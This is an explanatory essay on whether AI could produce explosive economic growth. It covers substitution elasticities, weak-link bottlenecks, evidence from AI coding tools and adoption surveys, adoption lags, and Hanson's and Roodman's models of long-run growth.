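At an elasticity of 1 or more, enough of the free tasks can make up for any shortage of the others. Below 1, a shortage of nurses does much less harm than an equally large shortage of land, because people can retrain as nurses. (The 18% gain calculated earlier from making production free, on Hanson's 15% share, assumed an elasticity of 0 and workers who could move. At 0.5 it would be 38%.)

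The table's figures also depend on an unlimited supply of machines. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if AI adds only nine times the existing input to each automated task, output can rise at most tenfold, even with full automation.

They cite a study of the US economy that put the plausible range for the elasticity between machines and workers at 0.45 to 0.87. With mobile workers, the gain is 66-fold at the bottom of that range and about 50 million-fold at the top. Economists who agree on which tasks AI can do may therefore still disagree enormously about its effect on growth.

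### Why two centuries of automation did not speed up growth

An elasticity below 1 helps explain why machines have taken over so much work without making rich economies grow faster and faster. In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast-rising productivity often shrink as a share of the economy, while slow-improving ones take up more of it. Farming and manufacturing have shrunk this way in many countries. Economists call the resulting drag on growth Baumol's cost disease.

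Suppose half of all workers make furniture, half look after children, and people want the two in fixed proportions. Furniture makers become twice as productive every decade, while childcare workers' productivity stays the same. In the first decade, a sixth of the workforce moves from furniture to childcare, and total output rises 33%. It rises 20% in the second decade and 11% in the third. Output can never quite double, because that would require every worker to be in childcare, leaving nobody to make furniture.

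In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones put this effect into a model of automation. In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, so people eventually do almost none. Growth still settles at an ordinary 2% a year, and workers still receive about two thirds of all income, because their few tasks are essential and expensive. But this simulation includes no other technical progress. When Aghion and colleagues let the machines improve as well, growth generally did not stay steady.

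### Weak links

Economists also call such tasks "weak links". The idea goes back to Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) compares an economy to a car. Some of the car's parts could probably withstand 300 miles an hour, but the other parts limit its speed. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) gives an example from research, where a computer can invert a matrix in an instant but a person still has to decide which one.

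Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, tried to quantify this. They assumed an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between tasks, lower than most estimates for machines and workers. They argue that those estimates also capture firms' ability to automate more tasks when wages rise, which makes substitution between the tasks themselves look easier than it is.

Their best evidence that the elasticity is below 1 comes from computers. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses should be spending a growing share of their income on it. The share of US business income going to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%. These figures come from a 2024 release, so they miss most of the recent spending on AI data centres. They also describe computers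 that could do far fewer jobs than current AI.

Jones and Tonetti then asked what would happen if AI made some tasks free and unlimited while the amount of everything else stayed the same. Software accounts for about 2% of the US economy. Unlimited free software would raise output by about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5, and by less than 1% at 0.3. Mental work that a person could do remotely on a computer accounts for perhaps a third of the economy, and unlimited amounts of it would raise output by about 19%. (The March draft rounds this to 18%.)

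The 19% gain is calculated as if everyone whose job disappears produces nothing afterwards. If they all moved to the remaining work and were as productive as the people and machines already doing it, the same formula would give a gain of 78%. The true figure probably lies between the two, because some people would be less productive in their new jobs, such as an accountant who became an electrician. Even 78% is a small gain from unlimited thinking at no cost. Spread over 20 years, it would add about three percentage points to annual growth.

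These calculations hold the set of automated tasks fixed. Jones and Tonetti also simulated an economy in which automation produces more ideas, and those ideas lead to more automation. If machines improve at the rate they have across US business since 1950, growth in income per person reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth is above 6% by 2030 and nearly 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

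Even in the slow simulation, growth eventually approaches 19% a year, though it takes centuries to get there. This long-run rate depends on a measure of feedback that Jones and Tonetti put at 0.95. At 0.9 the rate would be 9%, and above 1 growth would explode.

To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. By these estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in US business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They call the measurement "heroic". In their main estimate, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers improved at theirs. When they halved the rate of automation, that minimum fell to 0.1 points, so the historical half of their work depends heavily on ChatGPT's answers.

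They regard the two speeds as extremes, but the computer industry's past does not set an upper limit on what AI can automate. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because automation could come sooner than Jones was willing to consider. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the wider disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links. A survey by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, supports Coey's view, since experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy and less about how fast AI would progress.

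### More code, fewer releases

Software is a good place to look for weak links, because AI has changed it more than almost any other industry. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The tools ranged from autocomplete to agents that finish whole tasks alone. For developers who used all of them, the combined effects were:

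| Stage of production | Output compared with no AI tools |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Someone still had to check the code, fit it into the rest of the program and decide that it was ready. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. At that elasticity, if code accounted for nine tenths of the next stage, even unlimited code would raise the stage's output only 2.2-fold unless people put in more effort.

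In this model, a tool that helps with a late stage of production adds more to final output than an equally powerful tool that helps with an early stage. An AI that could reliably review code might therefore increase software releases more than one that wrote code even faster.

Customers were another weak link. The number of new apps in the Apple, Google and Chrome stores grew, but total use of new apps in the three months after release did not. Demirer and colleagues could not tell whether the extra apps were poor or customers needed time to find them.

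Counting releases may understate the gain, since one release can now contain more improvements. The data also leave out most software that companies write for their own use, and measure quality only through ratings and downloads. Developers chose whether to adopt the tools, so part of the rise in coding may reflect adoption during busy periods. However, Demirer and colleagues matched developers on past activity and found no sign of different trends before adoption.

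The fall from 180% to 30% is strong evidence that weak links matter while people still control the later stages. It doesn't show how much output would rise if AI took over those stages too, because the 0.25 figure applies to teams in which people still review and release the work. In the same model, human effort stops limiting a stage once AI's output there needs no review, so a team's output could rise much more when it no longer needs any human reviewers than it does in any case in the table.

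### When the last human tasks go

Erdil and Besiroglu make this reply for the whole economy. They agree that human tasks can hold back growth, but argue that none would stay scarce if machines could do them all. In Jones and Tonetti's model, too, growth explodes only when the last weak links disappear.

Automating the last few tasks also raises growth the most. If AI took over 1% of the original tasks every year in an economy with an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited machines and workers who could change jobs freely, output would grow by 2% in the first year, by 4% when people still did half the tasks, and by 23% when they did a tenth. Annual growth would pass 30% only as people's share of the tasks fell from 8% to 7%. Growth could therefore stay modest for decades and then explode, but a few tasks that resisted automation could also postpone the explosion indefinitely.

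Jones and Tonetti suggest that those tasks might include helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. A chatbot can't do any of these, so the reply depends on capable robots as well as software. The robots must also be cheap, because if a robot carer cost more than a nurse, the nurse would remain the bottleneck.

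Even such machines would need land and energy. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, buildings and towns cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and the sunlight that reaches the Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use. If output needed built-up land in fixed proportion, it could grow 67-fold before the land ran out. At 30% a year that would take 16 years, which is long enough to count as explosive growth, but the growth could not continue after that. The estimate assumes that every farm and forest would be built on, but it does not account for building upwards.

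The previous section's condition for accelerating growth, a β above 0.68, assumes that β stays constant. But if the elasticity of substitution between land and other inputs is below 1, land takes a larger share of costs as the other inputs become abundant, and β keeps falling. Growth could accelerate at first and then stop accelerating, possibly before it reached 30% a year, as Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge.

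As a rough check, they looked at how often new bottlenecks had appeared in the past. They counted one, slow population growth, while growth rates rose about 30-fold from those of the first farming societies. From that record they calculated a 40% chance that a new one would appear before growth sped up tenfold again. Their own estimate was well below that, because existing evidence places β far above 0.68 and because a switch from human to AI workers could produce explosive growth for a time anyway. One past case is very weak evidence about the odds, so the physical estimates deserve more weight than the 40%.

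Raw materials could run short sooner than land, because a new mine takes years to open. Physical laws also prevent some processes from improving much. Aghion and colleagues observe that computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have become only modestly more efficient. One reason is Carnot's theorem, which limits how much of an engine's heat can become useful work. Greater intelligence can't change that limit, but it applies to each plant separately, so machines that can build power plants could still supply more electricity by building more of them.

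Time is harder to multiply, because some tests take years however many automated laboratories run them. These waits delay new inventions but don't prevent anyone from making more of what already works, so they would slow growth that depends on invention more than growth that comes from copying factories.

People may also want some services only from other people. Computers have played better chess than any human for decades, but audiences still watch human tournaments, and many patients might prefer a human therapist to an equally good machine. Erdil and Besiroglu think such services might account for 5–10% of current tasks. With the elasticity of 0.7 that they consider realistic, automating everything else would raise output at least a thousandfold. Under less favourable assumptions, with people still doing a quarter of all tasks and an elasticity of one third, output would rise eightfold.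 If that took eight years, growth would average about 30% a year.

For those gains, nearly everyone whose job disappeared would have to become a therapist, teacher or performer whom customers value as highly as the existing ones. If the number of such people stayed fixed, the eightfold rise would shrink to a doubling. But this limit would apply to output measured at market prices. The number of power plants, computer chips or weapons could still grow explosively while gross world product rose slowly.

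## How quickly an economy takes up new technology

A machine that can do someone's job adds nothing to output until an employer buys it, installs it and reorganises the work around it. The adoption lag is the time between when a technology works and when it is widely used. Whether a large gain amounts to explosive growth can depend on how long this lag is. If a technology eventually raises output tenfold, the resulting growth averages 58% a year if businesses take five years to adopt it, 26% if they take ten, and 4.7% if they take fifty.

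A lag of constant length delays growth without slowing it. Suppose the best available technology would let output grow 30% a year, and businesses always run ten years behind it. Their output also grows 30% a year, although it is only about a fourteenth of what the best technology would allow. Growth slows only if businesses keep falling further behind. If they fall another six months behind every year, output grows 14% a year.

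### "A Surge, not a Singularity"

Max More's 1998 comment on Vinge focused on adoption. He doubted that AI would quickly improve itself, and also that a superintelligence would change the world within hours or weeks, even if it appeared suddenly. He thought computer scientists were more likely than economists to expect such rapid change. He argued that a superintelligence would need a lot of money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, and would mostly have to work at their pace. For example, it might design a better power station in an afternoon, but someone would still have to buy the land, sign the contracts and build it.

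More therefore forecast "a Surge, not a Singularity", with the economy changing continuously even after a sudden invention. He thought one superintelligence, or a few, would hardly speed up the economy. If superintelligence came from combining people with machines, which he thought most likely, it could spread quickly and bring faster change.

He said physical changes would take time unless "full-blown nanotechnology and robotics" arrived before the superintelligence. In that case, the superintelligence would presumably still need land and a permit for the power station, but it could build it without hiring anyone.

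Vinge replied only by pointing to his earlier reasons for expecting a very fast transition. He added that a slow one would be much safer and that he hoped for it. Gregory Benford sided with More, drawing on physics, where a friction term can keep a quantity from becoming infinite. He wrote that nothing works perfectly and that failures of power and support would interrupt any group that tried to race ahead.

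Hal Finney worried about the gap between that group and everyone else. He thought existing equipment and human conservatism might hold society back while laboratories produced ideas far faster than anyone could use them. He called this "social shear", with some people pushing ahead, others hanging back, and others trying to hold society together. He noted that shear often ends catastrophically. Hanson replied that growth had long worked this way, because there had always been many more ideas than people could use.

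Hanson's reply fits a lag of constant length, but Finney was describing one that grows. Anders Sandberg's comment offered a way to distinguish the two cases by comparing how fast technologies spread with how fast new ones appear. He concluded from a chart of past inventions that they were spreading faster and faster. In Sweden, for example, the mobile phone was nicknamed the "yuppie's teddy bear" in the 1980s, when only the rich had one, but by 1998 much of the population did. But if the arrival of new technologies sped up even more than their spread, differences between people would still grow. Sandberg also expected the time people need to learn and specialise to limit the pace.

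Vinge expected old equipment to matter less. He predicted an era of "throw-away" infrastructure, so good and so easy to install that people would have to adopt it even where they had invested enormous sums in older equipment. He admitted that the owners of that equipment might consider this a disaster.

Owners will replace working equipment only if the new equipment has a very large advantage, because they have already paid for the old. Suppose a telephone company spends $60 a year per customer on running its network. A new network would cost $40 a year per customer to run and $30 to pay off, or $70 in total. The company will keep the old network, though it would build the new one in a town that had none. Vinge's forecast holds only where the full cost of the new equipment is below the running cost of the old.

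### Electric motors and computers

Factory electrification is the usual example of a long lag between an invention and its economic effects. It is a central example in *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor 2025), an influential essay by two Princeton computer scientists. According to a summary of the essay, electric motors existed in the 1880s, but factories did not become much more productive until the 1920s.

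In 1990 the economic historian Paul David explained why electric power was slow to raise factory productivity. According to *new technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, which retells his argument, factory owners gained almost nothing by simply replacing their old power source with electricity. They benefited only after they gave every machine its own small motor. Architects could then leave out the heavy overhead shafts that had carried power through the building and design lighter, single-storey factories. Managers could arrange the machines in the order in which materials moved through them. Few owners would demolish a sound factory just to rearrange its machines, so part of the delay came from waiting for old buildings to wear out.

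David saw the same pattern in computers, whose effect on productivity had puzzled economists since Robert Solow drew attention to it in 1987. *The Innovation Tax* (2026), a study of AI in American banks, cites a 2000 finding by Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt that firms gained three to five times as much from computers if they also let more employees make decisions. Two years earlier, More had also used the example of computers, observing that they had apparently begun to raise productivity only in the previous few years, as companies redesigned their procedures.

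The lags may be getting shorter. The IMF (2025) published an article arguing that computers raised productivity faster, and by more, than steam had at a comparable stage. Baily, Byrne and colleagues, economists at the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve, expect generative AI to raise productivity but note that economies have historically been slow to absorb revolutionary technologies. In all these cases people had to work out how to reorganise their own workplaces, and a machine that could do this for them would shorten the delay.

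### Generative AI in 2025 and 2026

Surveys of AI use give very different answers depending on whom they ask. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* covers Americans aged 18 to 64. The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The consultancy Kent Applied gives recent national results from that survey on its page *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports figures from Ramp, a company that can see which businesses pay for AI. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia.

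| Measure | Result | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firms using AI, according to executives | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |
| Americans aged 18–64 using generative AI, August 2026 | 60.8% | Harvard University |
| Businesses in Ramp's data paying for AI, September 2026 | Over 50% | St. Louis Fed |
| Employed Americans using generative AI for work, August 2026 | 40.5% | Harvard University |
| US businesses using AI in the past two weeks, early October 2026 | 24.6% | Kent Applied |
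| Working hours that involve generative AI, August 2026 | 5.3% | Harvard University |
| Working hours saved by generative AI, August 2026 | 2.1% | Harvard University |

The Census figure is low partly because it gives a two-person shop the same weight as a national bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 18% of US firms used AI around the end of 2025, but those firms accounted for 32% of employment. Willison (2026) reports in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that by October 2026 the rate was 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees and 21.1% among those with five to nine.

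The trend in businesses' AI use is harder to measure than the level because the Bureau changed its question in November 2025. The old question covered only AI used to produce goods or services. On that measure, Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports a rise from 3.7% of businesses in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. The new question covers AI used in any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18% when it was introduced. Under the new wording, the share has risen about seven percentage points in eleven months. At that pace, half of US businesses would be using AI by late 2029.

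The share of workers using generative AI has risen much more slowly of late. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) gives a figure of about 41% for November 2025, nearly the same as Harvard's for August 2026. But generative AI spread very fast at first, reaching a similar share of workers in a third of the time personal computers took.

Most of this use is light. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) calls it "widespread but shallow", because workers in many kinds of job use AI but, for most tasks, fewer than half of the people who do them use it. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57% of the firms that had adopted AI used it in three or fewer business functions. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

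The effects on output have been correspondingly small. If workers used all of the 2.1% of hours saved to produce more, output would be about 2% higher, which is a little over half a percentage point a year over the nearly four years since ChatGPT appeared. But they may not use the time that way. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), a survey of Korean workers, found that users saved 3.8% of their time but mostly worked less intensely instead of producing more. Nine in ten of the executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. They expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three.

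These surveys may miss AI agents that work unattended for hours, but they suggest that something like Finney's social shear has begun. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code, while three quarters of American businesses told the Census Bureau in October that they had not used AI in the previous two weeks. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), based on data from the business version of ChatGPT, suggests the gap could widen, because larger firms and those with more software, data and know-how adopt AI earlier and may be better at fitting it into their work.

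### Whether AI will spread like earlier technologies

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if its abilities keep improving rapidly. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up to their essay, divides the process into four stages. Researchers develop a capability, companies build it into products, users learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. The last stage is the least predictable because it often needs many people to act together. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

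They argue that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new model overnight, but most may never use its new capabilities. Almost a year after OpenAI added its "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day.

That example also supports the opposite conclusion. As Narayanan and Kapoor report, use of the thinking models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. The obstacle had been having to choose a model from a menu, and OpenAI removed it with one update. The obstacles in air traffic control will take more than that to remove, so the forecast that adoption will take decades depends on how many of the remaining obstacles are like those.

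Narayanan and Kapoor think the most important limits lie outside AI, so an AI that improved its own design would not remove them. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if AI began improving itself.

*ai is not normal technology*, a reply to the essay, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports a related argument that future systems might overcome the obstacles to their own deployment. For example, an AI engineer might redesign a factory, which an electric motor could not do. The review concludes that current data fit both views. Fast uptake suggests weak barriers, while the lack of any economy-wide effect could mean slow integration or the early years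 of a process like electrification.

### What competition does to delay

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues that slow adoption would at worst postpone explosive growth. He uses "AGI" for AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. Since nobody knows whether it will arrive in 2030 or 2050, he considers a few years of adoption "a rounding error". He expects AGI to enter the economy more like skilled workers than like cars or trains.

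The comparison fits much office work well. A new accountant learns how the firm keeps its books, whereas a firm that adopted electric motors had to change its building. But skilled workers face delays too. A surgeon who moves abroad, for example, may wait years for a licence. Binder also says current systems are not close to AGI, so the 2026 surveys measure the spread of systems that still need a lot of help from their users.

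His main argument against long delays is competition. If one US state banned the robots, they would go to another. If the United States gave them up and China did not, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from building or importing the machines, and the temptation to use them would never go away.

Firms that delay adopting AI lose more to competitors when it gives those competitors a larger advantage. Suppose the firms that use AI start with 5% of a market, and none of the others copy them. If their sales grow 10% a year relative to the other firms' sales, they will need 31 years to reach half of the market. At 50% a year they will need seven years, and at 100%, a little over four. They would reach half sooner if other firms copied them and became AI users too. But if the advantage is as small as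 the 1.4% that executives expect over three years, a firm can delay for a long time and survive.

The same holds for countries. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023 while France kept its own running, and Germany could bear the loss. Forgoing an industry that doubled every year would be much harder, because a rival's output from it would quadruple in two years. Competition therefore makes long delays unlikely if AI is as productive as Binder assumes, but it is not evidence that AI will be that productive.

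Competition can also spread a technology without raising output much. Narayanan and Kapoor give legal services as an example. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write five times as many documents, neither can stop without hurting its chances, but the court still decides only one case.

### An industry that supplies itself

More and his successors mostly asked how quickly existing businesses would change. Binder's argument depends much less on that, because his automated factories, mines and power plants would eventually buy nearly everything from one another. In his account, this sector needs no human labour and nothing from the rest of the economy, and its growth doesn't depend on whether AI ever replaces doctors, lawyers or babysitters.

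Suppose such a sector starts at 1% of the economy and doubles every year, roughly the pace Binder estimates, while the rest of the economy does not grow. At constant prices, the whole economy grows 1% in the first year, 14% in the fifth and 39% in the seventh. Growth would pass the 30% threshold even if no existing firm adopted the new technology.

This is close to More's exception, in which robots and nanotechnology arrive first, though so far they haven't. Binder acknowledges that the economy has few autonomous robots and too few of the machine tools needed to make more. The new sector would have to start by competing with everyone else in the ordinary economy for equipment and construction workers. He expects the first doubling of electricity generation to take about four years.

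Vinge's throw-away infrastructure would make sense once growth was fast. Binder argued in an interview with Forethought, a research organisation, that cheap, disposable infrastructure suits a fast-growing economy. A solid building that lasts fifty years saves nine replacements of a shed that lasts five. If investors can earn 5% a year elsewhere, the building is therefore worth about 4.2 times the price of the shed. If money invested in machines doubles every year, the building is worth only 3% more than the shed, because a very small sum set aside now would pay for all the replacements. Disposable infrastructure of this kind is a result of fast growth, so it can't explain how fast growth would begin.

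A user who shared Fin Moorhouse's interview (2026) on an online forum objected that Binder's analyses showed that an industrial explosion was possible but gave very little indication of how likely it was. Its likelihood would depend heavily on the sector's early dealings with everyone else. The sector would need investors, who would expect it to sell something eventually, since trading only with itself would leave its owners with ever more machines and nothing to live on. It would also need land, mining rights, grid connections and courts to protect its property. Officials could refuse these most easily in the first few years, when the sector was small and added only a percentage point or two to growth.

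## What the long record of economic growth suggests

Growth has sped up enormously before, so economists can extrapolate from past accelerations without knowing which technology would cause the next one. Hanson tried this in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), which models two million years of output as a few long periods, each with its own constant doubling time. The first version is dated 11 September 1998, when Hanson was pressing the other debaters for a coherent argument for explosive growth, but he had already posted the abstract in June, in *Long-Run Growth Trends*.

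On 27 September Hanson told the Extropians that this trend was the strongest case he had heard for something like a singularity. He gave it "substantial credence" but wanted a theory to explain it. His best guess was that growth was limited by how fast the supply of workers could grow, and that uploads or AI would remove this limit. Three days later he announced his model of machines that replace workers.

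### Hunting, farming and industry

Most of Hanson's data came from Brad DeLong's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present* (1998). DeLong multiplied estimates of world population by estimates of income per person, and added a roughly fourfold increase since 1800 to allow for new kinds of goods. Hanson replaced the figures for years before 10,000 BC with newer ones that drew on genetic evidence, which gave him 54 data points.

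He fitted two models to them. One adds together four quantities that each grow at a constant rate, so that the fastest starts out tiny but eventually outgrows the rest. The other has three modes and allows each change of mode to be sudden or gradual. In the version of May 2000, the results were:

| Model | Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Speed-up over previous mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
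| Four quantities | Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | – |
| | Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 267-fold |
| | Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | 15-fold |
| | Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 4-fold |
| Three modes | Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | – |
| | Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246-fold |
| | Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 144-fold |

Hanson could find no natural interpretation for the 58-year mode, which seemed to be there only because the first model cannot otherwise represent a change as slow as the Industrial Revolution. He preferred the three-mode model, which has an extra parameter for how far each new mode replaces the old one. Farming replaced hunting abruptly because farmers and hunters competed for land and labour. The shift to industry was gradual because industry and farming helped each other. Better farming freed workers for factories, and farmers adopted industrial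 technology.

In the three-mode model, the transition to industry was only half complete in 2020. In March 2000, Finney doubted that the industrial economy could keep doubling every 6.3 years. Hanson replied that growth midway through a transition is half its final rate, which fitted the 15-year doubling time of the previous half century.

If so, growth should still have been speeding up. The fitted numbers imply that output would rise about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019. According to David Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Open Philanthropy, 2020), it only doubled. Adding an allowance for new goods at the rate in DeLong's series would raise the actual increase to about 2.3-fold, still well short of the implied figure.

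### From fifteen years to a few weeks

To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumed that its speed-up would resemble the earlier ones. His 1998 abstract gave a doubling time between one month and four years. The range is apparently so wide because the four-quantity model splits the Industrial Revolution into two steps. Another fourfold step would shorten a 15-year doubling time to about four years. A step like the one to farming, which was about 160-fold in an early version of the fit, would shorten it to five weeks. Once Hanson treated industry as a single mode, both past speed-ups were over a hundredfold, so the forecast no longer included a four-year doubling time.

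Hanson announced a revised forecast in March 2000 under the title *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, and in April he called it "a fantastic and radical prediction". But in the abstract of the final version, *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, he wrote only that history "weakly suggests" it. He repeated the forecast for general readers in a 2004 essay, *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, and in a 2008 article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum.

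| Version | Next doubling time | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1998 abstract | One month to four years | Within about 50 years |
| March 2000 | Weeks | Within a century |
| May 2000, three-mode model | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | Within a century |
| Final abstract | Days | Within a century |
| 2004 essay | 7 to 16 days | Within about 70 years |
| 2008 article | A week to a month | Around 2075, on one comparison |

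The 2008 article puts the speed-up at about 250-fold for farming, from a quarter of a million years to 900, and 60-fold for industry, from 900 years to 15. Applied to the 15-year doubling time, these give:

- 15 years ÷ 60 = 3 months
- 15 years ÷ 250 = 22 days

The article itself forecasts faster growth, with a doubling time of a week to a month. Hanson may have started from the three-mode model's 6.3-year doubling time, since dividing that by 60 and by 250 gives 38 and 9 days. Even at the slowest of these rates, a doubling every three months, an economy would grow 16-fold in a year.

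Two past speed-ups are too few to support a range as narrow as 60- to 250-fold. If the next one comes from the same distribution as the first two, it is equally likely to be the smallest, the middle or the largest of the three, so the chance that it falls within that range is one in three. Hanson also counted the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size every 34 million years, as an earlier growth mode. Including it adds a third past speed-up, of about 150-fold, and raises the chance that the next one falls within the past range to one in two, but brain size doesn't measure economic output. Both odds assume that there will be another speed-up.

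The date of the next change is even harder to forecast. Hanson assumed that each growth mode lasts for a similar number of doublings. In his 2008 article, hunting lasted for nine doublings and farming for seven, while industry had already reached ten, so by that measure the next change was overdue. He got a date of about 2075 only by comparing industry with the growth of brain size, which lasted for 16 doublings.

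Hanson also checked what his models would have predicted from data up to 1900. The four-quantity model predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, compared with 37-fold in DeLong's series. The match is impressive, although Hanson chose the form of the model after seeing the whole century. The three-mode model, which he preferred, predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it placed the change to industry 40 years too late.

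### If more people meant more ideas

The main rival reading has no separate modes. More people have more ideas, better ideas feed more people, and growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted world population to an equation of this kind, which Roodman writes as

growth rate = s × Y^B,

where Y is the size of the population or economy and s is a constant. If B is zero, growth is steady. If B is above zero, every doubling takes less time than the last and Y becomes infinite on a particular date. Von Foerster's date was Friday 13 November 2026.

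Roodman applied a more careful version of the model to world output since 10,000 BC. It included random shocks, such as epidemics, that could speed up or delay growth. He estimated B at 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%. The model's median date for infinite output is 2047. He did not expect output to become infinite, but thought it might increase greatly, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse if growth destroyed something it depended on.

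Growth has already fallen behind this curve. With a B of 0.55, a smooth curve that reaches infinity in 2047 requires growth of roughly 6.5% a year in 2019, nearly twice the actual average since 2000. Davidson adopts the usual explanation, that the loop broke when richer people began having fewer children. AI workers could restart the loop, and people could add them much faster than they can raise children.

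The two readings predict very different transitions. If growth had resumed Roodman's pattern in 2019, starting from its recent average rate, the economy's next four doublings would take about 16, 11, 7 and 5 years. Growth would pass 30% a year in the early 2060s, after decades of gradual acceleration. In Hanson's 2008 article, if the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal growth. Two years after that, it might have grown a millionfold.

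The difference comes from where the fast growth starts. In the smooth reading, the growth rate depends on the size of the whole economy, so it must pass through every value between 3% and 30%. Hanson imagined a new sector that grows at its own fast rate while still too small to affect the total, as early farming communities did among hunters. AI could follow either pattern. Growth might rise smoothly if AI adds workers throughout the economy, but an automated industry like Binder's, which buys mostly from itself, would look more like a new mode.

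History gives some support to the idea of sudden changes in growth. When Roodman fitted his model only to data up to 1700, it implied about a one-in-ten chance of output as high as that of 1820. He reported this in comments on Ben Garfinkel's essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, where he accepted that growth may speed up in episodes. He also thought there was a significant chance that those episodes were over, but he saw no simple theory of why they happen. Hanson had suggested that a new growth mode may become possible only once the economy is large or dense enough, but this leaves open what size the next mode would require.

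### Guesses about the ancient economy

Both readings rely on figures that nobody measured. DeLong inferred incomes before 1820 from population growth, using the relationship between the two from 1820 to the Second World War. In that period, each additional tenth of a percentage point of population growth went with about $117 more income per person. His series therefore contains almost no information about the ancient economy beyond the population estimates. Those estimates mostly agree, but DeLong warned that this did not make them correct. For 5000 BC, one authority gave a population eight times as large as the others did.

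When DeLong reprinted the work in Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014), he wrote that "lacking data, we can make data up out of thin air". He meant that slow population growth shows most people lived near subsistence. Skeletal evidence supports this, since adult men in preindustrial farming societies averaged about 63 inches tall, compared with 69 today. This is good evidence that people were poor, but it cannot show whether world output doubled every 600 years or every 1,200.

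The series also does not closely fit either reading. Output doubled about every 560 years between 1000 BC and 200 BC, but its doubling time over the next 800 years was about 2,700 years, even though the economy was larger. Hanson's models do not explain such swings, while Roodman's treats them as random shocks.

Garfinkel reviewed the evidence for *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* and found most premodern data "extremely unreliable". He was confident that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but found almost no evidence that this continued a much older trend. He thought a single transition fitted the evidence at least as well. *A note on historical economic growth*, a response to the debate, describes the past as a reasonable though ambiguous fit with acceleration. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth rates in DeLong's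 data rose roughly in line with the size of the economy, so the same data can support either reading.

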